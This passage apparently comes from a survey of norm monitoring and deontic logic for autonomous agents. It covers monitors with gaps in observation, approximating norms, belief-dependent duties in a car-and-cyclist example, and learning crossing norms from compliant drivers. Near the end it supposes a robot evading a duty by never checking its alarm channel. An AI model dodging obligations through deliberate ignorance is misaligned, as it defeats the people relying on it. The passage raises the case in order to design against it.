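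A monitor may fail to observe what the robot did. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) works out what it can still conclude. If a microphone picks up the announcement, the robot has fulfilled its obligation, but if the microphone picks up nothing, the robot may have been silent or out of range. A camera can show that the robot violated a prohibition by entering the ward, but an empty recording does not prove that it stayed out. A monitor with gaps in its record can therefore confirm fulfilled obligations and violated prohibitions, but not violated obligations or fulfilled prohibitions.

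The paper proposes reconstructing missing actions from the states before and after them. If the robot was in the corridor at noon and beside bed 4 a minute later, it must have entered the ward, even if no camera covered the door. Without this reconstruction, the monitor in the paper's worked example would have detected none of the violations.

The condition of a norm can be hidden as well. To avoid false reports, the 2015 monitor applies a norm only when it is certain that the norm's condition holds. In dyadic logic a checker can do somewhat better by evaluating the record in every context that might be the real one. Suppose nobody knows whether there was an emergency:

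| What the robot did | If there was no emergency | If there was an emergency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed out | Compliance | Violation | Undecided |
| Entered and announced itself | Violation | Compliance | Undecided |
| Entered silently | Violation | Violation | Violation |

Entering silently violates the announcement norm whether or not there is an emergency, so the checker can report that violation without knowing which is the case, but it cannot also report a violation of the ward norm.

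Designers can also change the monitors or the norms. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) proposed adding monitors until together they can observe all the agents. This may be costly or impossible, so *Norm approximation for imperfect monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) keeps the monitor and replaces the norm. Its method constructs an approximation of the ideal norm that the available monitor can check perfectly, and no other such approximation detects more violations of the ideal norm. If the hospital has no microphone but can tell whether the loudspeaker has power, it might check the norm "if the robot enters, its loudspeaker ought to be on". A robot that violates this norm also violates the announcement norm, but one that enters silently with its loudspeaker on goes undetected.

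Some norms have no useful approximation. Suppose the robot ought not to memorise patients' faces, and nobody can inspect its memory. A robot that memorises faces and one that does not may produce identical records, so the monitor can never prove a violation. The hospital could forbid cameras on the robot, or require the robot to keep an inspectable log of what it stores, so that a missing log is itself a violation. Neither substitute means quite the same as the original norm. If the norm comes from a statute or a contract, the hospital may have no power to replace it. The monitor should then report "cannot be verified", which does not mean that the robot complied.

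### Norms that depend on beliefs

The robot also has limited sensors, and it has to act on what it believes. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) presents a logic for this case. "Doxastic" means concerned with belief. The logic's conditional obligations come from an explicit list of norms rather than a ranking. When a norm's condition is true, its obligation comes into force by factual detachment. The condition can refer to the agent's beliefs. Bc means the agent believes c, and B̂c means it considers c possible.

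In one example, an autonomous car may have to move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, although a cyclist could be there. The norm "do not move right if you believe there is a cyclist" does not apply if the car is merely unsure. To cover that case, the condition has to be B̂c, which means that the car cannot rule out a cyclist.

Engesser and Ciabattoni then give each norm a positive weight and look for the decision with the smallest total weight of violations. Suppose an emergency vehicle is approaching. Failing to move right for it has weight 1, and moving right when a cyclist is there has weight 2.

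| Decision | No cyclist | Cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A car that can't tell whether there is a cyclist minimises the worst case by not moving right. If there was no cyclist, moving right would have been better. A checker with all the facts would therefore report a violation, even though the car chose correctly given the information it had.

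The mismatch disappears if the norms refer to beliefs from the start: "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist" and "do not move right if you cannot rule one out". A car that is unsure then breaks no norm by staying where it is, whether or not a cyclist is there. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the best decision by the agent's beliefs and the best decision by the facts coincide under three conditions:

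- Every possible decision is consistent with the facts, beliefs and norms.
- The conditions of the norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs and choices, and the agent has settled beliefs about which norms exist and about any content it does not control.
- The agent's beliefs about the fixed facts are true, though it may have no belief about some of them.

Under these conditions, a program can efficiently translate the problem into weighted MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem with existing solvers.

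Weights can also represent fallback duties, because breaking both the ward norm and the announcement norm always has a higher total weight than breaking the ward norm alone. When many norms interact, though, the designer has to choose the weights carefully. The worst-case rule also ignores probability, so a cyclist with a one-in-a-million chance of being present counts as much as a likely one.

When a norm depends on what an agent believes, the agent can avoid a duty by staying ignorant. If the robot ought to enter only when it believes there is an emergency, a robot that never checks the alarm channel never has to enter. The logic cannot express a duty to have a certain belief, but it can express a duty to act, so the hospital could require the robot to check the channel every few seconds. Article 20 of the AI Act addresses the same problem by including providers that have "reason to consider"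 a system non-compliant. This depends on the evidence available to the provider, which a belief operator alone does not capture. To apply any such norm, a checker also needs a record of what the agent believed, or what evidence it had, at the time.

### Learning a norm from compliant behaviour

Because writing norms is difficult, a program might instead learn them by watching agents that already comply. In *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, Sulc (2026) tried this with simulated cars at a pedestrian crossing. Under the hidden norm, a car may enter the crossing only on green, with no emergency vehicle present and no pedestrian closer than three metres, and it must not stop on the crossing. Sulc trained a neural network on observations of 300 compliant drivers to learn which moves are permitted in each situation. Around 81 of the 216 situations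 never occurred in the observations, including every case of a green light with a pedestrian nearby.

Sulc therefore added a written rule that a car must never be on the crossing with a pedestrian. The rule is correct but incomplete, because it does not cover pedestrians one or two metres away. Sulc also added the principle that some move is always permitted, which corresponds to axiom D of standard deontic logic. The test used 2,000 new drivers, half of whom broke the norm. The table shows averages over five training runs.

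| Method | Violations flagged, pedestrian on crossing | Violations flagged, pedestrian 1–2 m away | Compliant waits flagged | Compliant drivers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit only observed moves | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Learn from drivers alone | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Learn from drivers, then filter by the rule | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Learn with the rule and axiom D | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

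The network trained only on drivers' behaviour let cars drive at pedestrians on green, because green always meant "go" in its training data. Using the rule as a filter fixed all the cases that the rule mentions and no others. Training with the rule extended some of its effect to nearby cases, but the resulting network still missed 71% of the violations with a pedestrian one or two metres away, and its detection rate varied widely between runs. Axiom D had a clearer benefit, because it led the network to classify waiting as permitted where the rule forbade entering, although no driver had demonstrated waiting there. The filter left the car with no permitted move in these cases and flagged every wait.

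Compliant behaviour also cannot show whether an action that nobody takes is forbidden or permitted. The hidden norm allowed cars to wait at a green light even when pedestrians were farther away, but no driver did, and no method learned that waiting was permitted.

A more basic limit for dyadic logic is that Sulc's obligations are one-place, and agents that always comply never show what to do after a violation. A program could observe a perfectly obedient robot for years without seeing it enter the ward on an ordinary day, so it would have no evidence about whether an unauthorised entry requires an announcement. Someone therefore has to write down the contrary-to-duty norms. The observations can still help with the other norms because they show which situations nobody has demonstrated, and an expert could review 81 of those in an afternoon.
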